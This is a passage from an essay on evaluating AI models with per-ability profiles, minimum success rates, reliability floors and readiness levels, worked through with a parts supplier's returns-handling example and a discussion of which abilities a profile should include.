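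A low index also does not mean that a model is good. A model two standard deviations below the human average on every test would have an index of zero. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of 0.47, because a perfect score is 2.5 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics but only 1.6 above it in the puzzles. If that model's mathematics score dropped from 15 to about 11.7, its index would fall to zero. The index may help a developer track successive versions on a fixed set of tests, but it is not useful to a buyer as a pass mark.

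### One job and two models

Suppose the parts supplier wants a model to handle returned orders. The model has to read the customer's letter, count the parts in a photograph, apply the warranty terms and write a reply. The supplier sets a minimum success rate for each ability, based on what mistakes would cost, and tests two models on 300 past returns chosen at random.

| Ability | Minimum | Model A | Model B |
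|---|---|---|---|
| Reading letters | 90% | 99% | 96% |
| Counting parts | 95% | 90% | 98% |
| Applying the warranty | 90% | 99% | 97% |
| Writing replies | 85% | 96% | 93% |
| **Average** | | **96%** | **96%** |

The averages are equal, but only model B qualifies. Model A is better at three of the four abilities, yet it would refund the wrong number of parts in one return out of ten.

Giving more weight to counting would not solve the problem. Suppose counting makes up 40% of the score and the other abilities 20% each. Model B then beats model A by 96.4 to 94.8. But a third model that scored 94% at counting and 100% at everything else would get 97.6, so the supplier would choose it even though it doesn't meet the supplier's minimum for counting.

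The minimums also have to allow for luck in the sample. A model that gets exactly 95% of 300 photographs right may well have a true success rate below 95%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least that high, the supplier should accept no more than eight errors, and Model B made six.

Even model B could disappoint. If its mistakes in the four steps were independent, the share of returns it handled without any error would be

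0.96 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.93 ≈ 85%

A supplier that needs 95% of returns to be error-free would have to set higher minimums or have staff check some steps. It should also count errors over the whole job, since a misread letter can lead the model to apply the wrong warranty terms.

### Which abilities belong in a profile

One objection to profiles is that researchers don't agree on what to measure. Morris and colleagues describe three options. A list of mental abilities has only ten to twenty entries, but nobody has shown that a model with a high score for memory, for example, will do well at work that uses memory. Practical skills such as bookkeeping are easier for buyers to interpret, but one European catalogue lists about 14,000 of them. A list based on how people already use AI fits current demand but will always lag behind changes in it.

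Prunty and colleagues also started with 18 abilities, though not the same ones as ADeLe. They dropped two because GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash gave conflicting answers about which questions required them, then merged the other 16 into eight by combining abilities that the same questions tended to require. Different questions might have led to different groupings.

The ADeLe Team, which includes the method's creators, replies that the initial choice matters little if researchers then check which dimensions predict success. This has some support, since Zhou and colleagues found that six of their dimensions predicted almost as well as the full set. But that result also supports using fewer numbers, because it suggests that the other dimensions add little to the predictions.

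The team also argues that a model can't be jagged if one to three underlying factors explain its performance. But a single factor can explain the differences between models that share the same weaknesses, as the six models tested by Prunty and colleagues largely did.

A more serious problem is that people overlook the abilities they take for granted. The employees in the survey seldom chose object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, perhaps because they use it without noticing. It was also the models' weakest ability. A warehouse manager listing what a job requires will probably include knowledge of the stock but forget the understanding that a box hidden behind another is still there. The researchers suggest having trained raters or a language model grade the work itself against rubrics, which would at least ensure that every ability on the list gets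 considered.

The list can also omit abilities that the job requires. ADeLe covers only text, so it has no scale for counting objects in a photograph. In *Humanity's First Exam*, misread images accounted for about three-quarters of the wrong answers. An ADeLe profile would therefore leave out the step that should worry the parts supplier most.

Ability may not be the only thing that matters. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adds propensities, which are tendencies in how a system behaves, such as how much risk it takes. A model can take too much risk or too little, so the supplier would have to set an acceptable range instead of a minimum.

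### What profiles cost and who can use them

A full ADeLe profile requires a model to answer all 16,108 questions. Zhou and colleagues found that a set of 6,179 gave nearly the same profiles, and *Scales++* (2025) uses similar scales to pick subsets of benchmarks that are cheaper to run. A developer could run the test once for each new version and publish the result, so customers would only have to grade the demands of their own tasks.

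The customer's own test need not take much more work than a test for a single rating. The supplier could score all four abilities on the same 300 returns, because each return involves reading, counting, applying the warranty and writing. The extra work is marking the four steps separately, which also shows where a failed return went wrong.

Setting minimums turns a profile into a yes or no, since a system qualifies only if it meets all of them. This answers another objection, that a chart with 18 spokes isn't enough for a manager to decide whether to approve a system. Morris and colleagues accept that information about jaggedness may confuse users, but with minimums the manager needs to see the chart only if the system fails.

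Profiles show failures within a single ability less well, because an average score can still hide them. Finer scales may not help. In *Humanity's First Exam*, most models had trouble with only one of the four versions of a spatial task. A rater using a rubric would probably give all four versions the same demand ratings, and a predictor based only on those ratings would then give each version the same chance of success.

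### Adding a floor and a readiness level

The supplier can deal with some of these failures by reporting a reliability floor next to each average. The floor is the lowest success rate the supplier has found for any recognisable kind of case. Ideally, a case counts as a success only if the model gets it right on every one of several tries. Suppose 24 of the 300 photographs show overlapping parts, and model B miscounts five of them. Its average for counting is 98%, but its floor is 19 out of 24, or 79%. Only one of its six errors was on another kind of photograph, so the supplier could send photographs of overlapping parts to staff and use the model for the rest.

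A floor can look low by chance, especially if the supplier divides its cases into many small groups. Suppose a model counts 98% of photographs correctly, whatever they show. If the supplier tests it on 20 kinds of photograph, with 50 of each, the model has about an 80% chance of scoring 94% or lower on at least one kind. The supplier should therefore retest the worst group on new photographs before reporting it as the floor. Even then, the figure is only the lowest rate found so far, and the model could do worse on a kind of photograph that nobody tested separately.

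A TRL can then summarise how realistic the tests were. The supplier measures the profile again under the conditions for each level, and the system gets the highest level at which it has met every minimum. This applies the minimum rule to a short list of abilities the job requires. The table shows a possible result for model B once staff have taken over the overlapping parts.

| Test conditions | Letters (90%) | Counting (95%) | Warranty (90%) | Replies (85%) | Result |
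|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL 4: tidy examples in the office | 98% | 99% | 99% | 95% | Pass |
| TRL 6: difficult past returns | 94% | 98% | 95% | 91% | Pass |
| TRL 7: live returns, with staff checking every result | 95% | 94% | 96% | 92% | Fail on counting |

Model B is at level 6 for returns without overlapping parts. A manager who oversees 50 such projects can compare their levels without reading 50 profiles. The team responsible for returns needs the row below, which shows that counting fell short in live use. If the cause turned out to be new packaging missing from the archived photographs, the team could add the packaging to its tests or have staff count returns in that packaging too.

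The rating should therefore come with the name of the use, the exact version of the model, the date of the tests, the minimums and the floor for each ability. Without the minimums, another firm could not tell whether a level 6 for handling returns required the model to count correctly 95% of the time or only 80%.
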